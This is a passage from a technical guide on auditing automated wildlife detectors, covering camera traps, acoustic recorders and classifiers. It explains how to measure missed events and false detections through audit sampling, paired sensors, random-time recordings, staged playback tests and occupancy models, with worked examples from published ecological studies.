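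An audit sample also becomes less reliable if people use it repeatedly to choose between models or thresholds. After 20 comparisons, the version that scores best may just happen to suit those 300 clips. Drawing new random clips each month prevents this, and the older ones can be used for training once the audit no longer needs them.

### A monthly schedule for a fixed budget

Suppose experts can make 600 reviews a month, which takes a little over three hours at 20 seconds each. For a device that keeps its rejected clips, a reasonable division would be:

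| Reviews | Clips | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Random detections | Precision |
| 300 | Random rejects: 100 from the highest-scoring tenth and 200 from the rest | Recall |
| 60 | Clips just above and below the threshold | Adjusting the threshold, and training |
| 40 | Unusual clips | Faults and new species |
| 100 | Blind second reviews of every event found among the rejects, plus a random selection of other audit clips | Expert error |

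The random clips should come from every site and, unlike those in the gibbon study, from several dates each month, including windy ones.

One month of checks can reveal a collapse in recall but not a small decline. If conditions stayed the same as in the worked example, checking 3,600 rejects chosen at random over a year would narrow the interval for recall from 52–87% to about 65–75%, and sampling by score band would probably narrow it further. With 20 sites, that would be 180 checked rejects per site. If a site's 180 were chosen at random and none contained an event, probably fewer than 2% of all that site's rejects would contain one.

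If experts can do only 200 reviews, most should go to randomly chosen detections and rejected clips, and to second opinions on any missed events. If the goal is only to find where a species lives, most reviews can go to the highest-scoring clips from each site and day instead. If a site suddenly produces many more detections or none at all, it makes sense to move some of the next month's reviews there.

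Whoever draws the sample should record why each clip was chosen and what chance it had of being chosen. Without those details, nobody can weight the results correctly later, and a folder of checked clips from several years will mix easy detections, difficult cases and random rejects in unknown proportions.

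## Measuring the events that were never recorded

Experts who check rejected clips can find events that the classifier missed, but only if the device recorded them. If 70 elephants passed one camera and 600 passed another, but each camera photographed 60, a review of the files would not show which camera had missed more.

A device can lose events without leaving any sign of them. *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates* (Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in Belize whose recorders saved four seconds of sound whenever a built-in detector picked out something like a gunshot. Howler monkeys often set it off too, so the files were also useful for a monkey survey. To limit the number of files, each recorder stopped for the rest of the hour after 100 triggers, which happened about 25% of the time. A recorder that reached the limit saved less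 than seven minutes of sound for that hour and missed any later gunshots in it.

To count events that were never recorded, a project needs evidence that doesn't depend on the sensor's trigger. This evidence can come from a continuous recording, a second sensor, recordings at random times or staged events.

### A continuous recording beside the device

Jumeau, Petrod and Handrich, in *A comparison of camera trap and permanent recording video camera efficiency*, put six camera traps in three low concrete underpasses beneath a highway interchange in eastern France. Beside each camera trap they placed a video camera with the same field of view, which recorded day and night. They counted each animal in view as an event, but treated repeat appearances of a species at the same entrance within ten minutes as one animal. Over 64 days, the results were:

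| | Events on video | Missed by the camera traps | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mammals, such as mice and shrews | 225 | 98 | 43.6% |
| Medium-sized mammals, such as foxes and cats | 12 | 2 | 17% |

The figure for medium-sized mammals comes from only 12 animals, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. The figure for small mammals is much more precise, and it is high even though the cameras were set to high sensitivity and stood only 2 metres from the entrances. The cameras missed animals mainly because they passed too quickly. They missed a far larger share of events lasting three seconds or less than of longer ones, and some mice probably crossed the view in under a second.

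The cameras missed a larger share of the animals that entered the underpasses than of those that turned back, which made the underpasses look less useful than they were. Some animals went in and later came back out undetected, which had the opposite effect.

Sixty-four triggers produced photographs without an animal. The video showed that animals had caused 54 of these triggers (about 85%) but did not appear in the photographs. The published false-trigger rate of 3.8% is a share of photographs (320 of 8,415). As a share of triggers, the rate is 8.6% (64 of 747).

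Software that deletes empty photographs would therefore have deleted the only trace of those animals. The times of the empty photographs are at least worth keeping, because an empty picture in a quiet underpass probably means something ran through. The same inference doesn't hold for a camera facing long grass, where wind can cause thousands of empty pictures. Jumeau and colleagues expect animals to cause a smaller share of the empty pictures in open habitat.

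A continuous reference takes a lot of time and money. The team recorded 9,234 hours of video and watched it at five times normal speed, which would take about 1,850 hours, more than a working year. They tried to save time with the video system's motion detector, but a setting sensitive enough to catch every animal would have selected almost all the footage. The video equipment cost about €3,700 per camera, compared with €750 for a camera trap. The team recommends camera traps for routine monitoring and continuous video for occasional checks.

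A project can reduce the work by watching video from randomly chosen days, but if events are rare, it will still need to watch many days. The underpasses averaged about 0.6 counted events per camera per day, so finding 100 events would take about 160 camera-days of video.

Equipment is now cheaper. In *Home security cameras as a tool for behavior observations and science affordability*, Goolsby, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used a $40 home security camera as the continuous reference for a trail camera recording two poison frogs in a terrarium. Over 96 hours, the number of events did not differ significantly between the two cameras. But the trail camera missed about 20 seconds of behaviour per clip, so it often captured only part of an event. Only 1.8% of the continuous footage showed any behaviour.

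They also checked for missed visits without using a second camera. In French Guiana, they placed cameras above small pools of water in plants, where male frogs leave their tadpoles, and checked the pools every day. A new tadpole without a matching recording meant the camera had missed a visit. Footprints, dung and damaged crops could serve the same purpose, though they reveal only visits that leave a trace.

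A reference recording can miss events too. A continuous recorder beside a triggered one picks up the same wind, so a call that the wind drowns out will be missing from both. Recall measured against the reference covers only the events that someone could find in it.

### Estimating the total from two sensors

Two imperfect sensors can also provide an estimate of how many events both missed. Suppose sensor A detects 120 elephants, sensor B detects 100, and 60 elephants appear in both sets. Sensor A detected 60 of the 100 elephants that B found, so its recall is about 60%. If its 120 detections are 60% of the total, the number of elephants is:

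total = (detected by A × detected by B) / detected by both = 120 × 100 / 60 = 200

By the same reasoning, B's recall is 60 of 120, or 50%. Together the sensors detected 160 different elephants, so both missed about 40. Allowing only for chance, these counts put the total between roughly 180 and 220.

The method needs accurate clocks to match detections of the same elephant. The detections must also be correct. If 20 of A's 120 detections were really wind, the corrected estimate would be 100 × 100 / 60, or about 167 instead of 200.

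Both sensors must cover the same space. Guerrero-Vázquez, Zalapa and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of two side-by-side camera trap deployments on estimations of richness*, put pairs of cameras at ten sites in a Mexican forest and pointed them 50 to 60 degrees apart to cover more ground. One set of cameras made 246 records and the other made 199. The combined total was 298 after the researchers merged records of the same species within an hour. This implies an overlap of 147, from which the formula would give a total of 333 and a recall of 74% for the first set. Neither figure would mean much, because an animal that crossed only one camera's view was not a miss for the other, and two different foxes within an hour could count as a match. The arrangement was good for its intended purpose of finding more species.

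Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that 300 elephants passed, 100 of them during storms when neither sensor worked. Of the 200 that passed in calm weather, A detected 120, B detected 100, and both detected 60, as before. The formula still gives a total of 200 and a recall of 60% for A, because the elephants that passed during storms are missing from both sets of detections. A's actual recall is 120 of 300, or 40%, but nothing in the data shows the difference.

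Partial dependence causes a smaller error in the same direction. If both sensors have a recall of p, and r is the correlation between their detections, then:

apparent recall = p + r × (1 − p)

If two cameras each have a true recall of 40% and their detections have a correlation of 0.5, recall appears to be 70%. Nakashima, Hongo and colleagues (2022), in *Double-observer approach with camera traps can correct imperfect detection*, tried to correct for this with a statistical model that allows for correlated detections. In simulations with a true recall of 40%, the model estimated recall at 42% when the correlation was 0.2 and 63% when it was 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, it also estimated 3.1 animal passes per site instead of the true 5. Two cameras provide too little information to distinguish high recall from a tendency to miss the same animals. The researchers consider the method reliable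 only up to a correlation of about 0.2.

Careful placement can lower the correlation between two cameras' misses. When Nakashima and colleagues simulated two fast cameras on the same tree, the correlation was 0.53, because both tended to miss animals at the edge of the view. It fell to 0.27 when they counted only animals crossing a small patch of ground, and to 0.18 when the cameras watched that patch from different angles. The researchers then used paired cameras on 12 kinds of mammal in Japan and Cameroon. The cameras missed between 3% and 40% of passes, depending on the species, and did worst with Japanese field mice, even though the patch covered only about 1.6 square metres at a distance chosen to suit the sensors.

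On a hot afternoon, two infrared sensors may both fail to distinguish an animal from the ground, even if they view it from different angles. Pairing different kinds of sensor, such as an infrared camera with a timed one or a microphone with a camera, should help more. Their detections will usually still be somewhat dependent, because almost any sensor can easily detect a large, slow animal close by. This method is therefore more likely to overestimate recall than to underestimate it, if the sensors watch the same space and raise few false alarms.

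### Recordings at random times

A project with only one device can have it record at random times, whether or not the trigger fires, and log each of the trigger's decisions. Someone then labels every event in the random recordings and checks which ones the trigger detected.

Suppose a device records one random minute in every hour for 60 days, which makes 24 hours of sound. An expert finds 48 calls in these recordings, and the trigger had detected 30 of them. The trigger's recall is about 63%, with a range of roughly 47% to 76% if the calls are independent. The sample covers a sixtieth of the time, so the site had about 48 × 60, or 2,880, calls.

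The times should be random because a fixed schedule can coincide with something regular, such as a pump that starts on the hour. The recordings must also come from the whole period. Random files from a triggered recorder's card don't meet this requirement, because the card holds only what set off the trigger. Katsis and colleagues, for example, checked ten random clips from each of 58 sites, but all of them were clips that the gunshot detector had saved.

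Random recording works best for frequent events. If there is one gunshot a week, these random minutes would capture one about every 60 weeks. Timed cameras work on the same principle, and Newey and colleagues used them to find that motion-triggered cameras had missed many sheep.

A scheduled sample can also be used to measure a classifier's recall on continuous sound. *buzzdetect* (2025) describes software that listens for the buzz of flying insects, mostly bees, among crops in Ohio. To test it, Hearon, Johnson and colleagues labelled the first five minutes of every hour from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m. in one day's recording from each of five kinds of plant. The software classifies sound in pieces just under a second long. At the recommended threshold, 95% of its detections were correct, but it detected only 28% of the pieces that contained a buzz. The researchers calculate that about 300 labelled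 buzzes are enough to measure a recall of this size to within 5 percentage points.

### Staged events at known distances

Researchers who stage events themselves know how many occurred without needing a reference recording. Schuster, Walston and Little (2026) played the calls of six birds through a loudspeaker around two recorders in Nebraska (*Detection Range of Acoustic Monitoring Devices in an Open Grassland Ecosystem*). They used seven distances from 25 to 300 metres, four directions and three volumes, and repeated the whole set. A listener to the recordings could recognise 29.7% of the 6,048 calls.

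The average distance at which the listener recognised half the calls was 56 metres at medium volume (about 80 decibels at one metre) and 116 metres at high volume. The published figure for low volume is 25 metres, but even at that distance, the shortest tested, the listener recognised fewer than half the calls of every species. The distance also varied widely by species. At medium volume, it was 92 metres for the northern bobwhite and less than 25 metres for the grasshopper sparrow.

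The odds of recognising a grasshopper sparrow's call were 92% lower at one of the two recorders than at the other. The recorders were different versions of the same model and stood in differently managed fields, so either the recorder or the site could have caused the difference. A project should therefore test more than one of its devices. Wind had little effect, but it averaged less than 5 km/h, so the result doesn't apply to storms.

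Real birds are probably harder to detect because they face in all directions, whereas the loudspeaker always pointed at the recorder. The test also used a human listener, so it measured the recorder and the site but not a classifier. Running a classifier on the same recordings would measure all three together. For a device that sends alerts, the best test is whether a message about the staged event reaches somebody's phone.

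The average of a staged test is not the recall for real events, because the tester chooses the distances. If events are spread evenly over the ground, most of them happen far from the device. Suppose a recorder detects 90% of calls within 50 metres, 50% of those between 50 and 100 metres, and 10% of those between 100 and 150 metres. The three zones contain 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 of the area, so recall within 150 metres is:

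(1/9 × 90%) + (3/9 × 50%) + (5/9 × 10%) = 32%

A tester who played the same number of calls in each zone would have reported 50%. If the animals prefer a path or a stream near the device, the weights should reflect that preference instead.

### What silence means

Once a project knows a classifier's recall, it can calculate the chance of detecting nothing when a bird is present. With a recall of 30%, the chance of missing all of ten independent calls is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3%. If a bird that was present would be expected to call at least ten times, having no detections is fairly strong evidence that it wasn't there.

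Calls that share the same conditions provide much weaker evidence. Suppose that wind hides every call on one night in ten and that recall is one-third on the other nights, so the average is still 30%. If all ten calls come on a single night, the chance of missing them all is:

0.1 + 0.9 × (2/3)^10 = 12%

That is four times the previous figure, and even with a hundred calls that night, there would be a 10% chance of recording none. With one call on each of ten nights, the chance would fall back to about 3%, provided the weather on one night didn't affect the next.

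*The Optimal Number of Surveys when Detectability Varies* illustrates how much extra effort this can require. In one of its examples, a survey lasting three times the average wait for a detection gives a 90% chance of finding the species if the detection rate is constant. If the rate varies strongly between visits, a survey of that length has less than an even chance of reaching the 90% target. The survey must last 8.5 times the average wait to be 90% sure of reaching it.

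Recall can differ greatly between sites. The insect-buzz detector found 34% of the audio pieces containing a buzz in mustard but only 12% in pumpkin. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing ten such pieces in a row would be less than 2% in mustard and 28% in pumpkin. An hour without a detection is therefore much stronger evidence that there was no buzzing in mustard than in pumpkin.

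Other noise also lowered the detector's recall, from 36% when a buzz was the only sound to 21% when crickets were calling, 10% when a car passed and 6% when a plane flew over. Recall was 56% for loud buzzes and 5% for quiet ones. Hearon and colleagues note that the figures for cars and planes understate the loss, because the noise sometimes hid a buzz from the person labelling the recording too.

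Dividing by recall can correct comparisons between sites:

estimated pieces with a buzz = detections × precision / recall

Precision was 97% in mustard and 75% in pumpkin, so 100 detections would represent about 285 pieces with a buzz in mustard and 625 in pumpkin. The correction matters less for finding the busiest time of day. Hearon and colleagues found that the daily pattern looked much the same even at very strict thresholds, where recall was lower still. But if crickets start calling every evening, recall will fall then, and insect activity will seem to fall too.

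Some events also make no sound. A bee that lands in a large squash flower may walk around and feed for a long time without buzzing, and a classifier with better recall would still miss the bee. Hearon and colleagues recommend adding some visual counts or netting, which can find insects that the microphone cannot.

### Estimating presence from repeated visits

Ecologists call the repeated-visit correction described earlier an *occupancy model*. It estimates the share of sites where a species is present and the chance of detecting it there on each visit. For an unattended recorder, a visit is usually one day of recordings. The basic model assumes that the chance of detection is the same at every occupied site, or that known factors such as forest cover explain the differences.

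Suppose a species is detected on both of two visits at 32 out of 100 sites, on one visit at 16, and on neither at 52. The 48 sites with a detection had 80 detections between them. For two visits, the model's estimate of the chance of detection, p, is:

p = 2 × 32 / (2 × 32 + 16) = 80%

The chance of missing the species on both visits is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The 48 sites where it was detected are therefore 96% of those occupied, and the total is 48 / 0.96 = 50. By the model's estimate, the species was present at two of the 52 silent sites, but the model doesn't identify which two.

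This calculation goes wrong when detectability varies between sites, as in the simulated landscape described earlier. Rhinehart and colleagues compare that landscape with one where the chance of detection is the same at every occupied site. Their assumptions lead to these expected results from two visits to 100 sites:

| | Detected twice | Detected once | Never detected | Estimated as occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
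| 50 sites occupied, 80% chance of detection at each | 32 | 16 | 52 | 50 |
| 80 sites occupied, chance of detection mostly near 0% or 100% | 31 | 18 | 51 | 52 |

The counts are almost identical, so no formula could reliably tell the landscapes apart after two visits. In the second landscape, the model misses 28 occupied sites because the birds there were so hard to detect that they hardly affected the data.

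Rhinehart and colleagues simulated 9,000 surveys to see how common the problem is, with birds moving around territories placed at random near the recorders. A bird was easier to detect if its territory surrounded the recorder than if it lived at the edge of the recorder's range. Detectability clearly differed between sites in 93% of the simulated surveys with the most occupied sites. It also differed in all three of their field surveys, which covered the wood thrush, the eastern whip-poor-will and the American woodcock.

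The basic model's estimates were on average 10% too low with two visits and 3% too low with twenty. Individual estimates ranged from 94% too low to 400% too high, the latter enough to turn a true share of 20% into an estimate of 100%. A model that lets detectability vary between sites did better with many visits, but with only two its estimates averaged 28% too high, because two visits provide little information about that variation.

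Standard checks often missed the problem. In half the simulated surveys, the checks needed more than six visits to reveal the differences between sites. In the field, they needed three visits for the wood thrush, seven for the woodcock and 14 for the whip-poor-will, whereas most occupancy studies make five or fewer. A model may therefore pass such a check after three visits only because there is too little data to reveal the problem.

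An unattended recorder can supply many visits cheaply, which is its main advantage here. But consecutive days may not be independent, because they often share the same weather, or the same bird may be away at the other end of its territory. Rhinehart and colleagues recommend removing days with unsuitable wind or rain and days that are too close together. Days when the recorder was faulty, for example because its battery was dead, should also be removed, since the model would otherwise treat them as visits on which the bird was not detected.

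### How false detections distort the estimate

The basic occupancy model assumes that every detection is correct. If each visit to an empty site has a 2% chance of a false detection, the chance of at least one in 30 visits is 1 − 0.98^30, or 45%, so the model would count nearly half the empty sites as occupied. More visits reduce the harm from missed events but increase the harm from false detections.

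The insect-buzz detector wrongly reported a buzz in about 0.3% of the audio pieces without one. At that rate, a full day without insects would still produce about 280 detections. These errors make little difference when comparing busy fields, but they mean that a single detection can't prove insects were present. *Passive Acoustic Data as Phenological Distributions* notes that for bird calls, too, occasional errors matter little among thousands of correct detections, but one error can change a site's recorded status from unoccupied to occupied.

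The effect also appears in surveys done by people. In *Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species*, a study of pikas (small mountain mammals), an average of 4.3% of call detections were false. Ignoring false detections of all kinds raised the estimated share of occupied sites by 9%. Many of the false call detections were probably real pikas calling from just outside the survey site, so the errors were more about location than species.

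Raising the score threshold also removes correct detections, so *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* (Ogawa, Gosselin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses the scores to estimate which detections are false. In simulations, it was mostly more accurate than simpler models, but for five farmland birds in Germany it was no better at predicting where people had found the birds in separate surveys.

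Katsis and colleagues tested several such models on the howler monkey recordings from Belize. They checked more than 4,000 clips and confirmed monkeys at 32 of the 58 sites, or 55%. A basic occupancy model gave 57% using only the highest-scoring clip from each of ten days at each site, which a person checked. Two models that relied on raw scores without checking gave 72% and 91%. A simpler model that allows for false detections gave 56% at one threshold but was wrong by up to 45 percentage points at very low thresholds.

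When a species calls often and the classifier works well, having a person check a few good clips is therefore simpler and safer than modelling the errors. However, the 55% is the share of sites with monkeys in the recordings, not the true share of sites with monkeys. A troop that never set off the gunshot detector would be missing from all of these estimates.

### How to report an absence

A species can be present at a site even if it is not detected in the recordings. To infer that it is absent, researchers need to know p, the chance of detecting the species on each visit if it is present, and N, the number of visits. If the visits are independent, the chance of missing a species that is present is (1 − p)^N.

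*Optimising monitoring efforts for secretive snakes* applies this to 19 sites in a survey where each visit had a 33% chance of detecting snakes if they were present. At that rate, 80% confidence that snakes are absent requires four visits without a sighting, 90% requires six and 95% requires seven, although seven visits strictly give 94%. Because the 33% was uncertain, 95% confidence could require from five to 12 visits. Thirteen sites had too few visits to meet the 95% standard. Surveyors had found no snakes at six of them, and according to the study, those six should not be declared empty without more visits.

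The conclusion also depends on how likely the species was to be there in the first place. *Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability*, a study of amphibians in southern France, uses a formula that includes this:

N = [ln(α / (1 − α)) − ln(γ / (1 − γ))] / ln(1 − p)

Here γ is the probability that the species was present before the survey, and α is the highest probability of presence that a project will accept after N visits without a detection. With p at 30% and α at 5%, a site needs three visits if γ is 10%, nine if it is 50%, and 15 if it is 90%. The value of γ can come from earlier records of similar sites, but the report should state it so that readers can substitute their own.

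For events such as gunshots, an upper limit on how many occurred is more useful than a yes or no. If events are independent and a device detects none, the 95% upper limit is about 3 / recall. With a recall of 30%, a month without a detection is compatible with up to ten gunshots. Hunters often fire several shots on one trip, so the shots are not independent, and it may be safer to count trips and measure recall per trip.

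Prince and colleagues could not set such a limit for the New Forest cicada, despite three seasons without a detection, because they had measured recall on recordings from Slovenia rather than in the New Forest. A useful report states the recall at the site, how it was measured, the area it applies to, and the hours when the device was working in suitable conditions. It gives the hours lost to faults and noise separately.

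For example, a report might describe a recorder that was in place for 60 nights but lost eight to a flat battery and 12 to strong wind. It detected no gunshots on the remaining 40 nights. In tests on calm nights, it detected 80% of staged shots within 300 metres, so there were probably fewer than four shots in that area on those 40 nights. The recorder provides no evidence about the other 20 nights or anything farther away.
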